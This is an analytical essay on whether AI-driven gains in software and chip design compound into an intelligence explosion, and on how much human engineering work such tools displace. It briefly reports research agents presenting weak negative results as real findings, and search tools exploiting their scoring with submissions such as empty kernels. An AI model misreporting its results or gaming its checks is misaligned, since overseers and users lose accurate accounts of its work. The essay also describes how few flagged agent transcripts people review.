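AlphaEvolve helped Google speed up a matrix multiplication kernel, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google can use the saved computing to train a better Gemini, which may find another improvement. Progress speeds up only if the second improvement is larger than the first or takes less time to find. If each gain leads only to a smaller one, the gains soon become negligible, and together they amount to a one-off saving made over several rounds.

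### What a faster part does for the whole

Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computer design, limits what a single faster component can do. If the component takes a share s of the running time and becomes k times as fast, the whole job takes

1 − s + s/k

of its former time. For the Gemini kernel, k is 1.23 and the new time is 0.99, so s is about 5%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would shorten training by only about 5%.

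Repeating the same success also saves less each time. If AlphaEvolve sped up this kernel by another factor of 1.23, the saving would be 0.8%, because the kernel would take up a smaller share of the total. A third round would save 0.7%. Google can move on to other components, and savings across many of them could total far more than 5%. But a faster kernel hardly helps improve the next component, except by slightly reducing the compute needed for the search.

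Such savings are also small compared with the growth in the number of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate it grows by 1% every three days, so a 1% saving on a large training run, though worth a lot of money, brings the next model forward by very little.

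Kernel speedups are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. By contrast, by their figures, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, about 2.5 times a year, doubling the kernel's speed would equal about nine months of algorithmic progress.

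Amdahl's law also explains how a loop can start fast and then stall. Suppose training needs two kinds of work, and AI tools improve only one of them. If the computing costs add up, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

where A₁ is the efficiency of the part that AI doesn't improve and A₂ that of the part it does. With A₁ fixed at 2, repeated doublings of A₂ give:

| A₂ | Overall efficiency | Gain over the previous row |
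|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | – |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% |

Overall efficiency cannot exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making trained models run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing architectures. The evidence on kernels and architecture search fits that expectation.

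### When one gain leads to another

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, to describe whether gains compound or fade. The number depends on how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

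Suppose better chip layouts let the same money buy 10% more AI training in the first generation, a further 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, with each gain half the one before. Compounded, these gains would never total more than about 21%. This pattern is plausible for layout because there is a limit to how much rearranging the same blocks can shorten the wires.

Google reports that AlphaChip's advantage has grown with each TPU generation. This doesn't establish that the gains compound, because the advantage would also grow if each gain were smaller than the last. Successive gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5% put a method roughly 10%, then 16%, then 18% ahead of an unchanged baseline. To show that the loop is strengthening, Google would have to show that the gains from one generation to the next are getting larger, and that better TPUs helped to cause this. Its published comparisons measure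 wirelength and don't separate the effect of better chips from that of more training examples or better software.

Fast progress alone doesn't settle whether the gains compound either. As *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes, AI can improve rapidly without amplifying itself, for instance when companies keep buying more chips. A loop can also pass the threshold for self-amplification before anyone can see progress accelerate.

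### A growth model

Economists have a standard model for this kind of question, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it has two main quantities. A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing, and R is the amount of research effort. Efficiency then grows at the rate

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If R stays fixed and β is positive, growth slows down.

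Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling their efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that the chips can run, so R rises in step with A and the growth rate becomes proportional to

A^(λ − β).

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research.

*GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model of the economic effects of automation, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, so r is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.08, or about 6%. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the tenth takes about seven months. If β is 0.48 instead, r is 0.83 and the tenth doubling takes about 20 months. A loop that barely passes the threshold can speed up slowly, because the pace depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio.

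#### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio is easier to find. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, then R^λ × A^(−β) must have stayed constant, which means that

r = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort).

r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year, a natural-log growth rate of 0.92. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which multiplies by nearly 2.4 each year, a rate of 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07.

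He also collects earlier estimates, including those by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho at Epoch AI (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
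| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. Estimates vary by domain even within a single study. *GATE* takes a value of about 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' work across several kinds of software, whereas their estimate for chess is 0.83. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes their study as the most detailed on software returns at the time, but calls its evidence for accelerating growth inconclusive.

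The calculation also depends on what counts as research effort. AI companies have bought far more computing for experiments while hiring staff, and if computing grew faster than headcount, a calculation based on staff alone overestimates r. These figures come from decades in which people did the research, so applying them to the flywheel assumes that automated researchers would get the same return. They may not, because they could be better at small optimisations than at finding new directions.

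Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out what the higher estimates of r would imply, using values of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace would increase tenfold within about 18 months. The researchers include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They regard the evidence as preliminary and list several things that might slow progress.

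#### More workers or better ones

In the simple model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

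Efficiency and capability have to improve together. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but progress still has to wait for people to do the rest, much as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without any extra automated workers. Growth accelerates in the long run only if the returns to efficiency and capability are both above 1.

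The return to efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. To estimate the return to capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. His formula is

return to capability = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R).

- g_h = 1.93 is the yearly growth of the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to doubling every 131 days.
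- s = 0.46 is the share of that growth due to better software, as opposed to more computing.
- k = 1.31 describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. With this value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.
- σ = 0.61 measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.
- g_R = 0.86 is again the growth of research staff.

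The result is about 3.5, far above the threshold. But it depends heavily on k, which comes from only 96 tasks in METR's tests. Those tasks have clear endings and measured completion times, and long research projects may be harder to automate than the pattern suggests.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on noisy historical data. The comparison between the returns is more robust, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws.

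This result is encouraging for tools that improve kernels, compilers and device placement, because they act on efficiency, the likelier bottleneck. But to keep Tadepalli's return to efficiency above 1, efficiency would have to grow by a factor of nearly 2.4 a year, as fast as the research staff in his data. A kernel that can at most double in speed can't sustain that growth for long, so most of it would have to come from better training methods, data and model designs.

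### Experiments need chips

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing that runs automated researchers. Research also needs computing for experiments, and that may be the more serious limit. An automated researcher that proposes a new architecture still has to train a network to find out whether it works, as early architecture search did with 12,800 networks.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu show how the condition for explosive growth changes with σ, which here measures how easily research labour can replace computing for experiments. In the notation used above, the conditions are:

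| How well labour replaces computing | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ > 1) | λ > β |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Poorly (σ < 1) | β < 0 |

If labour can easily replace computing, automated researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run, and the simple condition r > 1 still applies. If labour is a poor substitute, extra researchers soon run out of computing to test their ideas. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, and if they did, human researchers alone could have set it off.

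In the middle case, 1 − γ is the weight of labour in research. If r is 1.25, that weight must be more than 80% for the gains to compound. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing large models. If labour's weight is also about a third, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than every central estimate in the table. This is only a rough guide, because the other two-thirds of the cost covers more than experiments, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on how computing is treated.

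Companies use a great deal of computing for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ from changes in relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

Whether the gains compound depends heavily on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. However, researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and they might learn to predict more. In architecture search, sharing weights among candidate networks cut the computing needed by a factor of more than a thousand,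 but the resulting scores often ranked good networks in the wrong order.

Some algorithmic improvements may also need more computing before they bring any benefit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computing used for training. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Doubling A alone leaves C at 100, because there isn't enough computing to make use of the better algorithm. Doubling T as well raises C to 400. If much of AI's algorithmic progress is like this, a software loop would keep stopping to wait for more chips.

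Training runs add a further delay. Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can take three months or more, which would allow at most four generations a year if each had to start from scratch. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a trained model, though nobody knows how far that approach can go.

### Three loops with different speeds

Discussions of the flywheel often treat software, chip design and chip production as one loop, although a gain takes much longer to come back round in some of them than in others:

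| Loop | What improves | When the next AI system benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Kernels, compilers and training methods | Within days or months |
| Chip design | Circuits and layouts | After design, manufacture and installation, which take years |
| Chip production | The number of chips | After companies build factories and data centres, which also takes years |

A slow loop needs much larger gains per cycle to keep up with a fast one. Software improvements of 1% a month compound to nearly 13% a year. A chip that takes three years to arrive would have to be 43% better to match them.

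#### Designing chips faster

Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, wants to shorten the design stage. They told Sequoia Capital they plan to automate all of chip design, first for existing chip companies and later for firms without their own designers.

A closer fit between chips and current AI models would be mostly a one-off gain, since the mismatch can only be removed once. A shorter chip development cycle, however, could make every later improvement arrive sooner. Suppose design takes two years, and manufacture and installation take one. Halving the design time would cut the cycle from three years to two, so new chips could arrive one and a half times as often. Even instant design would leave a one-year cycle. AlphaChip handles only one step of the design, so its effect on the cycle is smaller.

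Ricursive's tools could also improve with practice, as AlphaChip can when it trains on earlier chips. But Goldie said Ricursive doesn't want to train its models on customers' designs, to keep each customer's data private, so work on one company's chip won't directly improve the tool for the next. Ricursive is relying on synthetic examples instead. The founders expect these to provide far more data than customers could, but they gave no results in the interview. Outside tests of AlphaChip are another reason to wait for independent measurements.

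Dean has long argued for a broader version of the loop. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, credits him with a plan for "a mutually-reinforcing loop of hardware and algorithmic design". Dean gave an example from Google's chips in which each side helped the other. The company built its first TPU around 8-bit integers before it was sure that trained models would work with such low precision. They did, and people now run models with 4-bit numbers, which need less hardware for each calculation.

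But people designed both the chips and the algorithms in that example, so it shows that better hardware and better software can reinforce each other, but not that AI design tools strengthen the effect. Using fewer bits per number also has a limit, since each number needs at least one. Dean told Patel that improvements in chip manufacturing now take three years instead of two, so the gains from designing hardware and software together also have to make up for slower progress in manufacturing.

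*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes the relationship between AI and hardware as a "virtuous cycle". Mirhoseini is one of the researchers behind this ten-year plan, which aims to make AI training and use 1,000 times as efficient. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it wouldn't require the rate of improvement to rise, because doubling efficiency every year would meet the target in ten years.

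#### Building more chips

In the third loop, better AI brings in more revenue or investment, which pays for more chips, which help to train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this loop is clearly already operating within AI companies, and that it could keep capabilities accelerating even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They add that companies fund much of their spending with outside investment rather than sales, so the loop depends partly on investors' expectations.

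Factories, electricity and local politics limit how fast gains in hardware can compound. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. Meta-optimisation tools can make each chip more productive, but they do little to get factories built or data centres approved. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software, where companies can start using an improved AI system to develop the next one almost immediately.

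### Has the software loop passed the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct test so far. Their rough calculation suggests that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for progress to accelerate without more chips or researchers, but they find that the loops seem to be getting stronger.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Their calculation follows one trip around the loop:

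1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. Research effort must then double to produce each doubling of efficiency.
2. Across past models, each doubling of training computing has gone with an increase of about 4.5 ECI points. They assume that a doubling of efficiency has the same effect.
3. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must make AI useful enough to double research effort. This requires an increase of about 15% for each point.
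4. In an Anthropic survey, engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's best model in the comparison was 16 points ahead of the one it had released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point.

By this estimate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. The engineers' fourfold figure would have to be roughly tenfold for the average to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high already. Even if it is right, it overstates the effect on research as a whole, because engineers' labour is only one of the inputs.

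But the conclusion is sensitive to the other numbers. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold gain each year across all stages. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so a fourfold increase in productivity would be enough. A twofold increase, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give about 4% a point, which is still too low.

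Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17% a point, just above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect newer models to add more to research than earlier ones did. However, research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

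Two of the economists, Cunningham and Whitfill, repeated this uncertainty when they discussed the paper for METR (2026), calling the calibration "very loose" and saying they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite the paper by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't a second measurement.

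In May 2026, Jack Clark, a newsletter writer and co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation rather than acceleration, since such a system could still improve more slowly with each generation if new ideas became hard enough to find. In a 2025 METR study of acceleration, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 8%.

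An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at making AI software efficient without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. A narrow acceleration would fit the record of the tools that rewrite kernels and schedulers, since these tools do best when a program can score every attempt.

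Better data could narrow the uncertainty. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no public figures for the last of these.

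## How much human work is displaced

A tool can save engineers' time even if its gains never compound. How much it saves depends on which part of a project it takes over. A project that uses automated search has six steps:

1. choosing the goal, such as a faster kernel or shorter wires
2. defining the search space
3. building the evaluator
4. searching for a good design
5. checking that the design works outside the search
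6. integrating it into a product and maintaining it

### Which steps the tools take over

All the tools described so far automate the searching. The other steps mostly stay with people, and some of them grow:

| Tool | Work it takes over | Work that remains or grows |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Trying out layers and connections | Choosing the permitted operations and the training recipe |
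| Planners such as Alpa | Dividing a network among chips | Listing the ways to split each operation, and modelling the costs |
| Learned memory mapping | Deciding which arrays go in fast memory | Maintaining the old rules as a fallback |
| AlphaChip | Positioning macros | Weighting the proxy cost, rerunning failed training and finishing the layout |
| AlphaEvolve and kernel writers | Writing and timing versions of the code | Building tests that the search can't exploit |
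| Research and coding agents | Writing code and running experiments | Choosing the question and judging the results |

Some of the work in the last column exists only because of the tool. For example, a team that writes kernels by hand doesn't need a test for empty kernels, because no engineer would submit one.

An example with invented hours shows how this affects the total:

| Step | By hand | First project with a tool | Later project with the same tool |
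|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defining the search space | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Building the evaluator | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Searching | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Integrating | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 92 | 45 |

The tool removes 97% of the human time spent searching, but only 8% of the total human time on the first project. Later projects need less than half the original time, because people reuse the search space and the evaluator. In those projects, checking is the longest step.

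These totals leave out the time needed to develop the tool. If setting it up takes F hours in all, each use takes v hours of human attention and the same job takes h hours by hand, the tool starts to save time after

F / (h − v) uses.

In the example, v is 45 and h is 100. If the developers spent 5,000 hours on the tool, and the first project took 47 hours more than later ones, F is 5,047 and the tool breaks even after about 92 projects. A memory allocator that runs in every copy of a compiler passes that point quickly, but a tool for an unusual problem may never reach it.

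The search space and the evaluator are hard to hand over to a tool because they depend on what Tschand and colleagues call tacit knowledge. Engineers know a lot that nobody has written down, such as the quirks of a particular processor or the habits of a team finishing a chip's verification. Designers can apply this knowledge without stating it, but someone has to turn it into a rule or a score before a tool can use it.

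### Machine hours and engineers' hours

AlphaChip's developers made the best-known claim about hours in their 2021 *Nature* paper. They said the method produced a chip layout in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers months of intense work. The 2026 San Diego study seems to show the opposite. Cheng and colleagues report that human experts needed under 12 hours for each design, while AlphaChip, starting from Google's pre-trained model, ran for 36 to 189 hours.

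| Design | AlphaChip | Cost | Annealing | Cost | Cadence's placer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 36 hours | $1,196 | 12 hours | $37 | 3 minutes |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 64 hours | $2,116 | 11 hours | $36 | 20 minutes |
| MemPoolGroup, 45 nm | 91 hours | $3,021 | 12 hours | $38 | 2 hours |
| Four joined copies of Google's Ariane | 189 hours | $6,238 | 10 hours | $32 | 5 minutes |

The costs assume cloud prices of $33.06 an hour for AlphaChip's eight GPUs and five other servers, and $3.21 an hour for the one server that annealing needs. The table gives no cost for Cadence's placer because its price depends mainly on the software licence.

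Slower hardware and longer training explain most of the gap between six hours and 36. On Ariane, the San Diego machines completed about 0.9 training steps a second, compared with about 2.3 in a log Google posted, so the same training took roughly 2.6 times as long. The researchers also allowed twice as many rounds as Google suggests. Dividing 36 hours by 2.6 and then by 2 gives about seven hours, close to Google's claim. Converting the time for the largest block in the same way gives 36 hours. Neither figure includes pre-training.

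The human figures differ because they almost certainly cover different jobs. The experts in the San Diego study each made a layout for a finished circuit that nobody was going to manufacture. At a chip company, the circuit keeps changing while the layout team works on it. The team revises the layout, waits for software to route the wires and measure the timing, and repeats this until the block meets its targets. "Months" probably includes all of that, whereas AlphaChip's six hours cover only macro placement, with the rest of the process still to follow. Comparing single layouts would therefore put a few hours of machine time against less than 12 hours of an expert's time.

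The choice between these baselines greatly affects the estimate of work saved. Google has reported 57 AlphaChip layouts in three generations of TPU and the Axion processor. If an expert would have needed 12 hours for each layout, the tool replaced at most 684 hours of work, or about 17 weeks for one person. If each would have taken three months, it replaced about 14 years of work. Saving 17 weeks would hardly justify a research project of AlphaChip's size, unless the layouts were also better.

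Machine hours also cost a company less than the same number of human hours. AlphaChip can run over a weekend while the engineer does something else. At the cloud price, its BlackParrot run costs as much as 12 hours of an engineer's work at $176 an hour. The equivalent rate is about $100 for Ariane and about $250 for MemPoolGroup. Someone also has to prepare the netlist, notice when training has failed and restart it. On these designs, annealing and Cadence's placer save the same human hours with much less computing. Cadence's placer predates the *Nature* paper, so conventional tools could already do this part of the job.

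The figures for AlphaEvolve's cache replacement policies, two days against months of human effort, should be read with similar care. Novikov and colleagues don't say how many people worked on the earlier effort or what those people had to build. A cache policy needs a simulator and a set of recorded requests before anyone can score it. If the earlier team spent part of those months making them, AlphaEvolve had a head start. The two days also appear to cover only the search, not the time engineers spent preparing the task and checking the answer. The claimed saving is still plausible for the search itself, because a program can test cache policies quickly and without supervision.

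### What users of automated machine learning still do

Automated machine learning (AutoML) tools choose a type of model for a user's data and tune its settings, and some also run architecture search. Companies sell them to people with little training in machine learning, so they are a good test of how much expert work automated search can replace.

Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used such tools on real problems, including fraud detection, medical research and travel recommendations. The researchers recorded which tasks each person did by hand and which they left to the tool. Counting the entries in their chart gives the following totals, in which a person appears only if they did the task at all:

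| Task | By hand | Both | By the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning business needs into an objective | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Collecting data | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning and exploring data | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Building input features | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Choosing a type of model | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Tuning its settings | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Refining and checking predictions | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Putting the model into service | 5 | 0 | 6 |

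The tools had automated the search almost completely. But participants spent about half their time preparing data, and did about 80% of that preparation by hand. Even a tool that did everything else instantly could only halve the length of a project.

Most participants said they built models much faster with the tools. On a five-point scale, they rated the improvement in speed 4.1 on average and the improvement in the models 3.9. Two reported that development took about a tenth of the time. Some used the time saved to search more widely. One data scientist examined 50 models in the time a team working by hand had needed for two or three.

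The tools also created work. A user of a cloud service had to restructure the data for every project just to suit the tool. A newcomer to machine learning spent longer than before because they wanted to explore the many unfamiliar models the tool suggested. Another participant spent hours trying to reproduce a model outside the tool that had made it, then went back to working by hand.

People also still shaped the search. All five users of open-source tools restricted the search space, mostly because a full search needed too much time or memory. An expert can do this from experience, but the tools kept nothing from one search to the next. Several participants also built a model by hand to check the automatic one, which repeated work the tool was supposed to remove. Six switched to manual development for their most important projects, where they had to explain and justify the choice of model.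 One participant said that the tool was faster than people but did nothing they could not do.

Xin and colleagues conclude that full automation is infeasible and suggest dropping the name AutoML. Their interviews, from 2019 and 2020, are good evidence of where human work remained at the time. They can't show how common each pattern was, since there were only 16 participants and the researchers found nine of them through personal connections. The conclusion about feasibility is also dated, because language models can now write code to clean and reformat data, which was the largest manual task in the study.

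### Agents that do research and engineering

AI agents are language models that can run programs, read the results and continue without further instructions. They can work on several of the six steps, so they are a stronger test than search-only tools of the claim that AI tools displace human work.

Anthropic uses its R&D Automation Index to measure AI's role in the company's own research. Raj describes the index's scale in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where no human takes part. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

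The index measures who does most of a task, but not how many hours of human work are saved. At AL4, a person still chooses the goal and supervises the work. Supervision might take an hour on a task that used to take a week, but another task at the same level could save much less time. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so outsiders can't easily check it.

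A METR study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, gives some outside support. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated the company's progress had sped up about 1.9 times, with wide uncertainty, but that researchers there used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements. In informal polls, some employees had guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company's pace also depends on other things.

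Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models and additional credit for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

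The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to the text but kept the same approach.

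These failures are mostly in evaluation. An agent that makes a kernel faster gets a measured time after each attempt, but a researcher has no automatic score for deciding what evidence would answer a question or when a line of work has failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step in a research session with a human researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This is compatible with the two rejections, because an agent can make sensible individual choices and still fail to abandon a bad plan.

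Agents have made faster progress at checking published results by reproducing them. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later. This kind of checking shows whether the reported numbers are right, but not whether the experiment was worth doing.

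The study by Kirgis and colleagues covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex to check whether the choice of model and software had caused the failures, and nearly all the failures recurred. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some, but the results suggest that in mid-2026 agents could replace most of the engineering hours in a research project while leaving the judgement to people.

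### The growth of review

When AI writes more code, people have more of it to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

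The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at the start and kept growing with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Splitting changes into smaller pieces doesn't explain the rest, because the additional pull requests were larger than before.

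The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the order, automated reviewers covered more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company undid or repaired changes no more often than before, so automated review may have been good enough, although those measures would miss faults that take longer to appear. The gains were largest in newer software and barely visible in the old code. The researchers expect the gains at this company to be close to an upper limit, because it paid for unlimited use of the tools.

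Other studies also suggest that AI-assisted coding adds to the work of code review. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI-assisted changes were more numerous, larger and sometimes poorly prepared, which led to tiredness and shallow or skipped reviews. Most respondents in the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported more pull requests and described careless AI-written submissions by newcomers as a burden. According to The Decoder, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026.

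Companies can respond by reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the most automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though only to about 40% in a fixed set of active projects. The software company StrongDM has gone further and tells its agents that people must not review the code.

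Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software. A faster kernel is easier to check automatically because a program can compare its output with the original kernel's, although the KernelBench cases show how such checks fail. If a meta-optimisation tool produces designs faster than people can check them, the company must still hire reviewers, automate the review, skip some of it or leave designs unused.

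### Do engineers become managers of algorithms?

The older tools poorly match advocates' expectation that people will manage the algorithms that design systems instead of designing systems themselves. A developer whose network passes through Google's compiler doesn't manage the memory allocator and may not know that it exists. The people who built the allocator did ordinary engineering work, which consisted of writing rules, a solver and tests. AlphaEvolve's users come closer to managing an algorithm, because they set a goal and adjust the scoring when the search exploits it, but most of that work is also programming.

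The description is much more accurate for engineers who use agents. An internal study that Anthropic published in October 2026 tracked "meta-work", which means setting up, directing and supervising AI systems. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions with AI in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents in these sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer. The company loses little from the wait if that person is busy with other work. But when the next step depends on the answer, the person's response time limits progress, so a faster agent barely helps.

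Even so, meta-work made up less than a quarter of the sessions. The study also found that managers moved in the other direction, doubling the number of code changes they made. Similarly, He and colleagues found that managers at the software company had the largest proportional gain in output. AI seems to be weakening the division between people who direct software work and people who do it.

People cannot closely supervise every agent. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. Automated monitors check every action and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. People look at about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, apart from the supervision that each agent's own user provides. At this scale, managing algorithms is itself largely automated, and people decide what the monitors should look for.

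### Tasks, hours and jobs

A company can automate a task without reducing anyone's hours, if checking the output takes up the time saved. It can also reduce the hours per project without cutting jobs, if it takes on more projects. And it can employ fewer people than it otherwise would have without dismissing anyone, by leaving jobs unfilled or never creating them.

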